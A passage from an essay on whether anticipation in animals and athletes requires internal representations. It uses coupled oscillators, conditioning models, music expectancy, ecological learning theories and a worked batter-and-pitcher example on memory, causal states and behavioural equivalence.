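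Stepp and Turvey draw the opposite lesson from this simulation, in which one arrangement produced anticipation both with and without the driver. Some philosophers treat the ability to go on without the thing itself as a mark of representation, but Stepp and Turvey suggest that supposed internal representations may really be couplings that have temporarily lost contact. This is possible, but it makes the disagreement partly about terminology. Once the driver has gone, *f*(*y*) and its recent past remain in the receiver, and a cognitive psychologist could call the same thing an internal model.

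A better reply is that the receiver doesn't need to copy the driver. Stepp and Turvey connected the chaotic Rössler system to a simple harmonic oscillator, whose equations describe a weight bouncing on a spring. The oscillator has two variables to the driver's three and cannot produce chaos on its own, but it still ran ahead of the driver. Stepp (2012), in *Emergence of Anticipation at Multiple Time Scales*, shows the lead developing after a few cycles.

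The choice of oscillator probably helped. On its own, it completes a cycle in about 6.3 time units, roughly as long as the Rössler driver takes, so it shared the driver's average rhythm but not its irregularities. The large error after an abrupt change occurred in this same pair of systems, when the driver departed from its usual rhythm.

Suppose the receiver dot has no speed of its own and moves only when the coupling term makes it move. It trails the driver by 5 centimetres with a delay of half a second, but leads by 2 centimetres with a delay of 1.2 seconds, although nothing in it resembles the driver's motion. A receiver with the right speed built in would lead by 12 centimetres at the longer delay. So delay alone can produce a small lead over a steady driver, but most of the 12-centimetre lead comes from a tendency in the receiver that happens to suit the driver.

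The receiver also needs delayed feedback from its own past state. Stepp suggests thinking of this feedback as one signal travelling along a fast path and a slow path, so a long nerve fibre might be enough to supply the delay. The delayed signal is an internal state, but it is a trace of what the receiver was doing, not a description of what the driver will do. Ecological psychologists can therefore claim that strong anticipation needs no separate forecast, but not that it needs no internal states.

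In *Intentionality of Strong Anticipation in Motor Behaviors*, Liu (2012) proposes a compromise in which coupling is basic and internal models make it more efficient. He compares a model to a coach advising someone who hits a target once in ten shots. The coach simulates ten shots, picks the best and tells the shooter to take that one. The coach would be useless if the shooter couldn't already shoot, and Liu thinks models depend on coupling in the same way. The comparison gives a good reason why an animal might have both, but it leaves open which of them explains a given movement.

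### Conditioning as coupling

In most of these simulations, the receiver stays in contact with the driver throughout. But in *Pavlovian conditioning*, the events come in separate trials, and an animal learns that one thing signals another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a sound signalled food. In Stepp and Turvey's example, an animal shivers and its blood vessels narrow when it gets cold. If a signal regularly comes before the cold, the animal starts to make these adjustments before its temperature falls.

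They took a model of this kind of learning from Barry Dworkin. Its main equation is

*V*(*t*, *j*) = *V*(*t*, *j* − 1) + *K*₁*S*(*t*, *j*) + *K*₂*S*(*t* + 1, *j*) + …

where *V*(*t*, *j*) is the learned response for moment *t* after *j* trials, *S* is the animal's direct reaction to the disturbance, and the *K*s are weights. The direct reaction depends on how much of the disturbance the learned response has failed to cancel, and on the delayed effects of earlier reactions. Because the sum includes reactions from slightly later in the trial, the learned response spreads to moments before the disturbance.

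A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose cold arrives at moment 3 with a strength of 1. After each trial, the learned response for each moment grows by half the animal's reaction at that moment plus half its reaction at the next. Reactions cannot be negative, and we ignore their delayed effects. On the first trial, the animal reacts to the cold with a strength of 1, so the learned response becomes 0.5 at moments 2 and 3. On the second trial, the animal therefore starts shivering at moment 2, before the cold arrives, and needs a direct reaction of only 0.5 at moment 3. The learned response at both moments rises to 0.75 after the second trial and 0.875 after the third.

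Stepp and Turvey rearranged Dworkin's equations to show a term that subtracts the learned response on the previous trial from the disturbance. This term has the same form as the receiver's coupling term, which is an outside state minus an earlier internal one. They take this similarity as some support for the idea that conditioning is a kind of anticipating synchronisation.

The resemblance is real, but it does not rule out explaining conditioning by inner estimates. The learned responses in the example (0.5, 0.75 and 0.875) exactly match those of a Rescorla–Wagner learner that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the actual outcome on each trial. Psychologists often treat that learner's value as an estimate of what is coming, so the same arithmetic can be interpreted as either coupling or prediction.

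The earlier internal state is also very different in the two cases. In the Rössler simulations, it had to last only 0.6 time units, a fraction of one loop. In Dworkin's model, it is a set of values, one for each moment of the trial, that must last until the next trial. The animal must also be able to tell how far into the trial it is to produce the right response at the right moment. The model does not distinguish between outcomes of equal strength, so it could not explain why a rat presses less for the particular food that has made it ill.

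### Tapping to an unpredictable beat

There is some evidence that people can behave like receivers. In Stepp's 2009 experiment, people used a stylus to keep a cursor on a target that moved in chaotic ellipses. The cursor lagged behind the stylus by varying amounts, so they had to move their hand ahead of the target, and their behaviour was consistent with the receiver's equation. But a person who had learned the length of the lag and used an inner model to allow for it would also have kept ahead.

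Stephen, Stepp and colleagues (2008), in *Strong anticipation*, made local prediction harder by asking people to tap in time with a chaotic signal. The signal had long-range correlations, meaning that its timing at one point was related to its timing many beats earlier. The taps also had long-range correlations, which were closely related to the signal's. Stephen and colleagues offered this as initial evidence that people adjust to a signal's long-range structure without an internal model that predicts each beat from the last few.

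A simpler process can also produce this result. Suppose a woman makes each interval between her taps equal to the interval she has just heard. Her taps will reproduce the series one beat late, including its long-range correlations, although she never responds to more than one interval at a time. A match in long-range correlations alone therefore can't show that people are sensitive to patterns over long stretches.

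Delignières and Marmelat (2014), in *Strong anticipation and long-range cross-correlation*, describe strong anticipation as the hypothesis that coordination does not rest on local adaptations. They compared the two series directly to test whether slow fluctuations in one go with slow fluctuations in the other. This test is stricter than comparing each series' correlations separately, but a person who copied each interval would also pass it.

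Coupling has a clearer advantage in explaining why people tap slightly before the beat of a regular metronome. Roman and colleagues (2019) simulated this with an oscillator that receives its own delayed activity as input. They compared the simulation with published data on people tapping alone and on pairs who tapped or clapped in turn. Since the model makes no separate forecast of the next beat, early tapping by itself is poor evidence that people make one.

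### What a listener expects in a melody

People also learn to expect particular notes. Someone used to Western music will usually feel that a scale is unfinished if the singer stops one note short of the top. Statistical theories explain this by what the listener has heard before. IDyOM, a computer model by the psychologist Marcus Pearce, learns from a collection of melodies how often each note follows various sequences of earlier notes. It then gives a probability to every possible next note and scores the one that comes by

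surprise = −log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability that the model gave that note in advance. The units are bits. If a certain run of notes leads to G half the time, to E a quarter of the time and to F sharp one time in a hundred, then G scores 1 bit, E scores 2 and F sharp scores about 6.6. Because the formula uses a logarithm, the scores of successive notes add up to the score for the whole phrase.

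Researchers can compare these scores with listeners' reactions note by note, and the probabilities are available before each note sounds. But a good fit would not show that listeners store counts of notes. Surprise might be what MacCorquodale and Meehl call an intervening variable, a useful summary of how reactions depend on past music. Koelsch, Vuust and Friston (2018) go further in *Predictive processes and the peculiar case of music*, arguing that perception is an active process in which the brain reduces the errors in its own predictions, and that music is an especially good example because it is built on predictable regularities.

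In *neural resonance theory*, Edward Large and his colleagues treat listening as a form of coupling instead. Groups of nerve cells oscillate, and they hold that music pulls these oscillations into step with itself. Large (2016) claims that the brain resonates to key and metre, and denies that it "computes" the key of a melody or "infers" the metre of a rhythm.

A playground swing shows how resonance could produce an expectancy. Regular pushes bring the swing into their rhythm, and if one push is missing, the swing still comes back on time. Similarly, a brain oscillation that has synchronised with a beat could continue through a short silence and peak when the next beat is due. In melody, according to the theory, notes whose frequencies form simple ratios produce more stable resonances, and listeners feel drawn from less stable notes towards more stable ones. The top note of a scale has twice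 the frequency of the bottom note, while the note just below the top has about 15/8 times the frequency of the bottom note. This would explain why a scale that stops one note short of the top sounds unfinished.

Harding, Large and colleagues restated the theory in a 2025 review article, *Musical neurodynamics*. In McGill University's account, the brain's natural oscillations synchronise with the music, and this replaces learned expectation or prediction. *A Dynamical, Radically Embodied, and Ecological Theory of Rhythm Development* adds that these oscillations are not representations of outside rhythms, because they are themselves physical rhythms. This reason is weak, since a paper map is a physical object and still represents roads. A more persuasive argument is that the laws of oscillation explain when the activity peaks, so claiming that the activity represents the beat adds nothing to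 the explanation.

The theories are hard to test against each other with rhythm alone. A model that stores an estimate of the beat and a model made of coupled oscillators can both adjust their timing and speed until they fit the sound, as *Dynamic models for musical rhythm perception and coordination* describes. Both would then continue through a silence, so a listener's readiness for a missing beat does not favour either theory.

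Arbitrary sequences would be a better test. An experimenter could invent a scale and make one note follow another nine times in ten, with no simple ratio between their frequencies. IDyOM would learn this pattern by counting, but the frequency ratio would give listeners no reason to expect it. A resonance theorist could add connections between oscillators that strengthen with use, as some models of rhythm already do. A listener's expectations would then depend on connections that past melodies had changed. The theory would still not need stored counts, but it would no longer be an alternative to learned expectation.

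### Separate pitches

A listener waiting for the next note can usually couple to a continuing beat, but a batter between pitches would have nothing continuous to couple to while the pitcher decides what to throw.

Continuous contact may not always be necessary. *Anticipatory synchronization with variable time delay and reset* (2008) describes a receiver that can run ahead of a chaotic driver with only occasional contact. Between contacts, the receiver can stay ahead only if its own dynamics carry it in a suitable direction. The driver also keeps following a fixed rule during these gaps, whereas no such rule connects one pitch with the next.

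Models of nerve cells can seem to anticipate unpredictable events. In *Dynamical mechanism of anticipating synchronization in excitable systems*, the same outside disturbance acts on both the driver and the receiver, and the receiver responds before the driver does, but still after the disturbance. Nerve cells like these might help a batter react to a pitch more quickly, but they would not make him ready for a fastball before the pitcher had moved.

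The batter's readiness at that point is more like leaving an umbrella by the door than keeping a hand ahead of a moving target. Dworkin's model comes closest to this kind of readiness, because its learned response builds up over separate trials. An ecological psychologist who extended the model to batting would have to explain how the values that carry over between trials differ from a record of earlier pitches.

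## Learning without a stored record

Ecological psychologists agree that practice changes people, but deny that it has to leave them with a description of what they practised. A radio tuned to a station tonight and then switched off will pick up the same station tomorrow, although it contains no recording of tonight's programme. Perhaps earlier pitches likewise change what a practised batter responds to without leaving a record.

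Some things a batter knows seem harder to explain in this way. Suppose a coach tells him one evening that tomorrow's pitcher, whom he has never faced, throws a change-up after two fastballs. He sleeps, and the next day, after two fastballs, he gets ready for a slower pitch. Ecological psychologists and their allies have several proposals about how the past can affect a swing, and the coach's tip is a hard test for all of them.

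### Learning which information to use

David Jacobs and Claire Michaels set out the theory of *direct learning* in 2007. Raja's *From Metaphor to Theory* quotes their contrast between this theory and enrichment theories, which hold that experts do better than novices because they have added knowledge to their memories and can draw more accurate inferences from it. Jacobs and Michaels held instead that "learning entails mere changes", for example in which patterns of light or sound a person responds to.

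Their theory describes three kinds of learning. In the *education of intention*, people learn to set better goals. In the *education of attention*, or *attunement*, they learn to rely on more useful information. In *calibration*, they adjust the scale of their actions to that information, as a driver learns how hard to press an unfamiliar brake pedal.

*Perceptual information supports transfer of learning in coordinated rhythmic movement* describes the variables a person could use in a task as an *information space*. Some variables correlate only loosely with what the person needs to know, while others correlate perfectly and so specify it. Learners often begin with simple variables, such as speed or distance, that are a good guide only in some circumstances. After training with feedback, they move through the space to better variables, a process called attunement.

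An invented example shows what such a path might look like. Someone has to judge when approaching balls will arrive, and each ball comes into view at the same distance. Its apparent size grows as it approaches. Apparent size divided by its rate of growth gives the time until arrival, a quantity that ecological psychologists call *tau*. A beginner might respond to the rate of growth alone and act sooner the faster the image grows. But the image of a wide ball also grows faster, so he will act too early for wide balls. We can put both strategies, and everything between them, on one line:

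information used = (apparent size)^*p* / (rate of growth)

When *p* is 0 he uses growth alone, and when *p* is 1 he uses tau. Suppose he has scaled his responses so that he judges balls of ordinary width correctly. The table gives his judgements when every ball will actually arrive in 400 milliseconds.

| Value of *p* | Ball half as wide | Ordinary ball | Ball twice as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 ms | 400 ms | 200 ms |
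| 0.5 | 566 ms | 400 ms | 283 ms |
| 1 | 400 ms | 400 ms | 400 ms |
| 1.5 | 283 ms | 400 ms | 566 ms |

The errors indicate which way *p* should change. When *p* is below 1, he acts too early for wide balls and too late for narrow ones, and when *p* is above 1, the pattern reverses. Jacobs and Michaels call this kind of pattern *information for learning*, because it specifies both how well the present variable is working and which direction of change would improve it. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* describes it as a vector field, in effect an arrow at every point of the space.

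Calibration corrects a different kind of error. If he were 50 milliseconds late for every ball, whatever its width, using a different variable for *p* would not help, and he would have to rescale his response. He also has to rescale whenever he switches variables, because the new variable has different values for the same balls.

However many balls a batter has seen, he needs to retain only a value of *p* and a scale factor, neither of which is a list of past balls. A Rescorla–Wagner learner's stored value isn't a list of past events either, but we can read it as an estimate of what is coming, whereas *p* only determines which features of the light affect the batter. It therefore has no effect when no ball is in view. Attunement could explain why a batter times visible pitches better after practice, but it could not by itself make him ready for a pitch before there is anything to see.

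The evidence for direct learning is still fairly limited. According to the blog post *A Test of Direct Learning (Michaels et al, 2008)* (2017), the original paper on the theory only reanalysed earlier studies. Michaels and colleagues then designed an experiment on *dynamic touch*, the ability to perceive an object's properties by wielding it, so that they could plot the results in an information space. More recently, *How to jointly control a ball trajectory on a moving board* applied the theory to pairs of novices who had to control a ball together. Performance improved overall across 30 trials, but two pairs got no better. They still came to use more relevant information, and the researchers suggest they may have needed more practice.

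This result is useful because it shows that the path through the space and success at the task do not always go together. If they did, "attunement" might just be another word for improvement. But the experiment does not count against internal models, since a pair learning a model of the board might also come to rely on more relevant information.

The coach's tip does not fit the theory well. It could educate the batter's attention if it told him where to look, but "two fastballs have gone by" is not a pattern in the light that reaches him before the third pitch. A theorist could enlarge the information space to include patterns that last for several pitches, but then the two earlier pitches would have to affect the batter while he waited for the third. The tip also comes without the feedback that moves a learner through the space. Perhaps it instead educates his intention, by giving him the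 goal of waiting longer before he swings. That describes the result of the tip but does not explain why he adopts the goal only after two fastballs.

### Tuning the nervous system

Direct learning describes which information people use, but not how the nervous system picks it up. James Gibson suggested in 1966 that the whole perceptual system "resonates to the external information", rather than the brain computing information from sensations. Raja points out that other ecological psychologists compared this to tuning a radio, and that the idea remained largely a metaphor for decades.

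Raja's own definition, which he first gave in 2018, is more precise. A person's activity in the surroundings generates information, and a perceptual system resonates when that information constrains the system's own activity. He writes this as

χ = *k*Ψ

where Ψ is the ecological information, χ is some variable of neural activity, and *k* describes the coupling between them.

Raja's main example is a 2009 study by van der Weel and van der Meer, who showed ten babies a shape that expanded on a screen as if it were approaching. They recorded a slow rhythm in the babies' visual cortex and calculated a tau value for both the changing brain signal and the shape. In the recording that Raja reproduces, the two values rose and fell together, and a straight line accounted for 95.9 per cent of the variation.

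That figure is less impressive than it looks because the researchers discarded data from the start of the recording, seven points in all, until the line accounted for more than 95 per cent. The length of the stretch that remained, 79.4 per cent, is more informative. Even so, two quantities that both change steadily during an approach will often be closely correlated, whether or not one drives the other. The study is some evidence that brain activity follows tau, but it does not show that the babies perceived the approach without any further processing.

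Raja's account of resonance concerns detection, not learning. He compares resonance to the way a guitar's body vibrates with its strings, and he acknowledges that guitars don't learn. A perceptual system that learns must change what it resonates to, much as some resonance theories of music allow connections between oscillators to strengthen with use. In Raja's equation, practice could change *k* or which Ψ drives the system.

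Either change could last overnight, as a radio dial stays where it is set. But in the equation, neural activity follows information that is available now. Between pitches there is no tau for the next ball, so a well-tuned system has nothing to resonate to. The tip also requires the batter to respond differently after one fastball than after two. A fixed dial would not allow this, so something would have to move it after each pitch, and that mechanism would carry the knowledge the coach gave the batter.

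### Habits of looking and moving

Some philosophers have added a theory of habit to ecological psychology to explain why experts act well with so little effort. They take it from the American philosopher John Dewey, who argued in 1922 that a habit is an acquired predisposition to respond in certain ways and to be sensitive to certain things, and that mere repetition is not essential to it. Dewey's habits are therefore unlike those in devaluation experiments, where a rat's lever pressing counts as a habit only if it continues after the food has lost its value.

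On this account, a skill is a sequence of habits in which each cycle of perceiving and acting disposes the performer to begin the next. Some habits are ways of exploring, as when an expert looks in the right place at the right time and finds information that a novice would miss. Other habits free the performer's attention. A novice squash player has to remind herself to return to the centre of the court after each stroke. Once returning has become a habit, she can watch her opponent instead. Because she attends to affordances, she can depart from her habits when the situation changes.

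The squash player might notice, for example, that her opponent tends to hit the ball to the right, and start running there after each stroke instead of to the centre. Defenders of the theory say that perceiving a new affordance is enough to explain this. But she can't see a tendency in a single stroke. She must have seen several, and the earlier ones must still be affecting her when she runs, so the example assumes the kind of learning it was meant to explain.

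Habit handles sequences better than resonance. With enough practice against this pitcher, a second fastball could come to dispose the batter to wait, just as finishing a stroke disposes the squash player to move to the centre. This disposition would last overnight without the batter having to recall any particular pitch. The coach's tip, however, works before any such practice. Defenders of the theory can allow for this, because they accept that people sometimes use representations, such as memories of particular events or words they say to themselves. They deny only that the control of skilled action always depends on them. If the batter reminds himself of the tip between pitches, his preparation may depend on a representation.

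### Hysteresis

Many thermostats show hysteresis, meaning that their present response depends on how the temperature got to its current level. One might switch the heating on when the room falls to 18 degrees and off when it reaches 20. At 19 degrees, the heating will be on if the room has been warming up and off if it has been cooling down. The switch stays in its last position until the room reaches the other threshold, so the thermostat responds differently without having a record of past temperatures.

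A batter could behave similarly, treating a pitch of middling speed as fast after several fastballs and as slow after several slow pitches. The two states in Gray's 2002 model could work like the two positions of the switch. Hysteresis therefore reasonably describes the effects of recent pitches that Gray found, and it doesn't require the batter to represent anything.

After two fastballs, this kind of hysteresis should leave a batter readier for a third, but the coach's advice makes him readier for a change-up. If the coach's words have altered the system so that two fastballs now push it the other way, the explanation lies in whatever the words altered, and calling the effect hysteresis adds only that the order of the pitches matters.

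A further difficulty arises if the batter takes practice swings against slow pitches the next morning. Those swings become the most recent part of his path, so they would set the position of a single switch. Yet he can practise against anyone without forgetting what the coach said about this pitcher. What he has learned applies only to this pitcher and has no effect until the batter faces him.

### Recent accounts of memory and advance information

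Recent ecological work on sport gives the past a larger role. In *The ecological dynamics of cognizant action in sport*, Araújo, Lopes and colleagues (2025) use *cognizant action* to mean behaviour that keeps to an intention through coupled perception and action. They deny that a performance is a ready-made solution stored in memory. In their view, a performer's skills are the synthesis of a history of interactions with the surroundings and emerge only in situations that call for them.

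Araújo and colleagues cite a virtual-reality rugby experiment by Correia and colleagues. The player with the ball faced a line of defenders that had a gap in one of three places or no gap. Experts passed more often than less skilled players into the two gaps that were harder to use. When there was no gap, the two groups chose similar actions. Araújo and colleagues conclude that a player's abilities alone cannot explain what he does. But we would expect the same result if the experts had stored knowledge about how to use gaps, since that knowledge would not help them when there were none. The gaps were also in plain view, so the experiment doesn't show how players prepare for something that has not happened yet.

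Araújo and colleagues include remembering among the ways the past shapes a performance, and they list memories among the components of the system that performer and environment form together. But they reject the idea of a stored script for the movement. Their view therefore allows a batter to remember the coach's words, as long as those words did not contain a ready-made script for his swing. They still need to explain what such a memory is, if it is not a representation of what the coach said.

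Ramsey, Dicks and colleagues (2022), in *Maximising Grip on Deception and Disguise*, deal directly with sequences of pitches, treating a run of fastballs as information on a longer timescale than the pitcher's movement or the ball's flight. They accept that such information correlates with what comes next without specifying it, so their account does not need a law connecting one pitch to the next.

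A pitcher who notices that the batter has adjusted to fastballs can throw something slower and draw him into swinging too soon. Ramsey and colleagues call this a *misleading affordance*, because the situation seems to offer the batter an action that will fail. The term describes an error without mentioning a false belief. But the third fastball in a row may look exactly like the first. If a slower pitch misleads the batter after the third fastball but not after the first, the light from the pitch cannot be what misled him, so the earlier pitches must have affected him.

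The same review describes an experiment in which karate athletes faced an opponent who repeated one attack every fourth action. Experts responded to this attack earlier and more accurately than intermediate athletes. Their task resembles the batter's, because an athlete who relies on the pattern has to be sensitive to how many actions have gone by. The athletes did use "information on a longer timescale", but that description does not explain how they kept track of it.

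Gray, whose 2002 model gave batters two states of expectancy, has since explored ecological explanations. In a March podcast episode, *An Ecological Account of Previewing and Using Advance Information*, Gray (2026) asks how we can understand the use of advance information, such as an opponent's tendencies, "from an ecological dynamics perspective". Another episode that month, from The Perception & Action Podcast (2026), which he hosts, contrasted the view that a decision is a mental event between perception and action with the ecological view that it emerges from the interaction of performer and environment. In July, the podcast previewed his book *Emergent Cognition*, which, according to its subtitle, rethinks "the Role of Thinking and Memory in Sports".

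Gray is now looking for an ecological explanation of the kind of influence he once modelled with expectancies. This does not show that he has rejected the earlier model, since his descriptions of the episodes do not mention it and he can rethink the role of memory without denying that it has one. The model and an ecological explanation could be compatible. If the expectancy states are intervening variables that summarise how swings depend on earlier pitches, an ecological theory might explain why that summary holds.

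In another episode of the podcast, from June, Gray and Carl Woods of the University of Queensland discussed how directing a person's attention differs from the knowledge people gain by practising an activity in its own setting. The batter who has only heard a tip about a pitcher lacks that knowledge. Yet words alone helped the expert batters in Gray's simulation before they had any chance to learn by doing.

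### What lasts overnight

A batter could write the coach's tip on a card and read it before going out to bat, so he wouldn't have to keep it in his head overnight. But he can also act on the tip without a card. Imagine a teammate of equal ability who never heard it. Both men sleep, wake up and see the same two fastballs, but only the batter who heard the tip gets ready for a change-up. If nothing around them differs, the two men must have differed during the night, even though neither was doing anything related to baseball at the time.

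Some ecological psychologists resist the idea that an unused skill is stored anywhere. On their view, a player sitting at a desk cannot hit a ball just then, but she has the potential to become someone who can once she picks up a bat and the right information is available to her. This is a fair warning against thinking of a skill as a stored object. But practice must have changed something in her that gives her this potential, since a person who has never practised does not become a good hitter by picking up a bat.

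The strongest objection to learning without a record is that the past events that tune a nervous system still leave a lasting change inside it. Most of the ecological proposals are compatible with this. The radio dial also stays where someone left it, and *p* keeps its value between one ball and the next. But ecological psychologists deny that the change describes anything. *On the Education About/of Radical Embodied Cognition* describes a learner as coming to live in "a richer landscape of affordances" rather than acquiring new knowledge.

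The reply is convincing for attunement and calibration, because we can explain how *p* improves a person's timing without supposing that *p* is about any ball, past or future. The reply is less convincing for the tip, where the change in the batter has to link two fastballs from a particular pitcher with a slower ball (a change-up) that has not arrived. This makes the effects of the change much harder to explain without mentioning change-ups, though it doesn't prove that the change is a description.

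Araújo and colleagues have a more general answer to critics who think that ecological theories leave out representations. They argue that a theory of the performer and environment as one dynamical system can include any missing processes that are physical, and that it is unclear how purely formal processes could affect a body at all. Most cognitive psychologists would say that the processes are physical, since they think that representations are physical states of the brain. A dynamical theory may well be able to include such states, but that would not show that they don't represent anything.

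The two sides sometimes predict different behaviour, which makes their disagreement easier to settle. If practice moves people along a path from rate of growth towards tau, their errors with wide and narrow balls should shrink together, and the improvement should carry over to any pitcher. An account based on a stored expectancy about one pitcher's habits predicts neither result.

An experimenter could also test how the coach's tip works by hiding the pitcher behind a screen, so that the batter sees nothing until the ball is in the air. If the tip only directs his attention to useful features of the delivery, it should make no difference to his stance or gaze before the ball appears. If he still prepares for a slow ball after two fastballs, attunement to the delivery cannot explain the tip's effect. A supporter of Dewey's account of habit could accept that result, but would have to explain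 how a single sentence from a coach can create a habit overnight.

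## What behaviour can prove about internal states

The batter who heard the coach's tip and the teammate who didn't illustrate a general argument. Two performers may face the same surroundings but respond differently because their pasts differ. The past is over, so it can affect what they do now only through something that exists now. Since their surroundings are the same, that something must be in the performers.

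The argument is sound, but its premises are hard to establish. People's swings vary for no particular reason, so one unusual swing proves nothing, and an experimenter has to find a difference that recurs whenever the players' pasts differ. The surroundings must also match in every respect that could affect the response. The racquetball experiment nearly met this condition, because the players faced the same blank wall whatever the odds had been.

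The conclusion is also modest, because the argument shows only that the performers differ, not where the difference lies, how long it will last, or whether it represents anything. If a slow pitch leaves a batter with more weight on his back foot, his posture carries the effect of that pitch into the next one, and it is as much an internal state as a change in his brain.

### A pitcher with a habit

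We can calculate how useful a memory is by inventing a pitcher who throws only fastballs and change-ups. After a change-up, he always throws a fastball. After a fastball, he throws a change-up 60 per cent of the time and another fastball 40 per cent.

Let *f* be the long-run share of fastballs and *c* the share of change-ups. Every change-up follows a fastball, and 60 per cent of fastballs are followed by a change-up, so *c* = 0.6*f*. The shares add up to 1, so 1.6*f* = 1. The pitcher therefore throws 62.5 per cent fastballs and 37.5 per cent change-ups.

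A batter who cannot remember the last pitch does best to prepare for a fastball every time, and he will be right 62.5 per cent of the time. A batter who remembers it should prepare for a fastball after a change-up, when he is always right, and for a change-up after a fastball, when he is right 60 per cent of the time. His overall accuracy is

0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.75

This pitcher's choice depends only on his last pitch, so remembering earlier ones would not help a batter. If a batter predicts the next pitch correctly 75 per cent of the time over a long run, and nothing he can see indicates the last pitch or the next, he must be retaining some trace of the last pitch.

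Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a general version of this for agents that bet on future events. The proof measures an agent's *regret*, the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent gives up. Suppose two pasts come up equally often and look the same at the moment of choice, but call for opposite bets, each of which succeeds with a probability of at least ½ + γ. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two pasts must have an average regret of at least

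2γ / (1 + 2γ)

The less certain of our batter's two bets succeeds 60 per cent of the time, so γ is 0.1 and the minimum regret is one-sixth. A forgetful batter who always prepares for a fastball has exactly this regret. He loses nothing after a change-up, but after a fastball he succeeds 40 per cent of the time instead of 60, a loss of one-third. The proof also covers agents that choose at random, so mixing his guesses can't lower his regret.

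But we can't detect a memory this way if it makes no difference to the task. Suppose the pitcher throws a change-up after only 40 per cent of fastballs. The best guess is now a fastball whatever came before, and a batter who always guesses fastball will be right about 71 per cent of the time. His guesses will be the same whether or not he has noticed that two change-ups never come in a row.

### Moving the memory to the scoreboard

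Suppose the first pitcher returns and the scoreboard displays his last pitch. A batter can follow a fixed rule, preparing for a change-up when the board shows a fastball and for a fastball when it shows a change-up. He will be right 75 per cent of the time without remembering any pitch. An experimenter who overlooked the board would wrongly conclude that he remembered the pitches, but could correct the mistake by changing what the board shows.

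| Scoreboard | Batter who remembers the last pitch | Batter who relies on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 75% | 75% |
| Switched off | 75% | 62.5% at best |
| Always wrong | 75% | 25% |

A batter who relies on a board showing the last pitch still needs the rule for using that information. He could read the rule from a card, but he would have to know how to read the card and act on it. The board can therefore replace his memory of the last pitch, but not everything that learning has changed in him.

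Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, define external memory by a similar comparison. They call an observation an *artifact* if it guarantees that something else happened earlier. A folded corner, for example, shows a reader that she has already opened the book to that page. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, we can leave out at least one observation without losing any information about what comes next. On their definition, an agent has moved some of its memory outside itself if it would need more internal capacity to do equally well without the artifacts.

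One set of experiments used simple learning programs that had to find a goal in a grid of 13 by 13 cells. A program that could see the shortest path marked on the grid earned more reward with 16 adjustable weights per action than one with 64 weights and no marked path. Someone else had marked this path, so it was more like a signpost than a memory. Another experiment, in which the path formed as the program explored, reportedly also found evidence of external memory. Because the weights hold what a program learns over its whole training, the results show that marks in the surroundings can reduce how much an agent has to learn. They provide less evidence about remembering a particular recent event.

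Ecological psychologists can welcome external memory, since it places part of remembering in the relation between performer and surroundings. But external memory can't explain what the racquetball players did.

### States defined by what comes next

Our batter needs to remember only the last pitch because all sequences that end in the same pitch give the same odds for the next one. *Computational mechanics*, a theory of pattern and prediction, generalises this idea. Its main concept is the *causal state*, a class of past sequences that all give the same probabilities for what comes next. *Tools for network dynamics* traces the approach to 1989 work by James Crutchfield and Karl Young.

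The invented pitcher has two causal states, one for pasts that end in a fastball and one for pasts that end in a change-up. Against other pitchers, a batter would need a longer memory. Suppose a pitcher repeats the sequence fastball, fastball, change-up. A batter who always prepares for a fastball is right two-thirds of the time, and one who remembers only the last pitch does no better, because after a fastball the two pitches are equally likely. This pitcher has three causal states, one each for no fastballs, one fastball and two fastballs since the last change-up. A batter who keeps track of them will always be right.

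*Computational Mechanics* (1999) proves that causal states are the smallest representation that still allows accurate prediction. To predict the first pitcher's odds as well as possible, a batter has to distinguish pasts that end in a fastball from pasts that end in a change-up, and he need not distinguish anything else. We can measure how much he has to retain by the entropy of the two states:

−(0.625 × log₂ 0.625 + 0.375 × log₂ 0.375) ≈ 0.954 bits

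A switch with two positions could store these 0.954 bits. The amount is slightly under one bit because the switch would be in one position more often than the other. Without knowing the last pitch, the batter's uncertainty about the next is also 0.954 bits. If he remembers the last pitch, his uncertainty is 0.971 bits after a fastball and zero after a change-up, which averages 0.607 bits. His memory removes only about 0.35 bits of uncertainty about the next pitch.

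*The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) equates the information a system stores with the information in its causal states. Here the system is the pitcher's sequence, which would have the same causal states if nobody were batting. These states determine what an ideal predictor has to distinguish. But to find out whether a particular predictor makes those distinctions, we have to test it or examine its internal workings, as researchers have done with some trained networks.

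*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) takes a related approach, describing a system's state through predictions of what an agent would observe if it acted in various ways. A woman in a dark bedroom might predict, "If I step forward, I will touch the wall" and "If I step left, I will bump into the bed." Enough of these predictions would replace a statement of where she is. The paper shows that a linear version of this description never needs more predictions than the number of states in the smallest standard hidden-state model. Our first pitcher can be described with one prediction, the probability that the next pitch is a fastball, which is either 1 or 0.4.

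Both approaches classify pasts by what follows them and don't describe a mechanism, so anticipating well does not prove that something has predictions inside it. A switch could move left after each fastball and right after each change-up. Someone who knows the pitcher's habit could infer from "left" that the next pitch has a 60 per cent chance of being a change-up, but the switch only responds to the last pitch. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, we can treat a predictive state as an intervening variable, which commits us only to saying that the batter distinguishes the two kinds of past.

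### Different insides, same behaviour

Suppose three batters face the first pitcher. Lee has an internal switch that records the last pitch. Max keeps a mental list of every pitch and checks the last entry. Ned has learned the odds of each pitch and prepares for the likelier one. All three prepare for a change-up after a fastball and for a fastball after a change-up, so we could not tell them apart by their behaviour, however many pitches they faced from this pitcher.

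Edward Moore studied the general form of this problem in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), which considers machines that an experimenter can examine only by giving them inputs and recording their outputs. Two such machines can produce the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs and still have different internal states. An example is a simple machine and a copy of it that also keeps a record that never affects its output, like the earlier entries in Max's list.

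According to *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, Moore also proved that in some machines any two states can be told apart by experiment, yet no experiment can determine which state the machine started in. This can happen because the input that separates one pair of states sends another pair into the same state, which destroys the evidence needed to tell those two apart. Similarly, a fastball thrown to find out what a batter expects will also change what he expects next.

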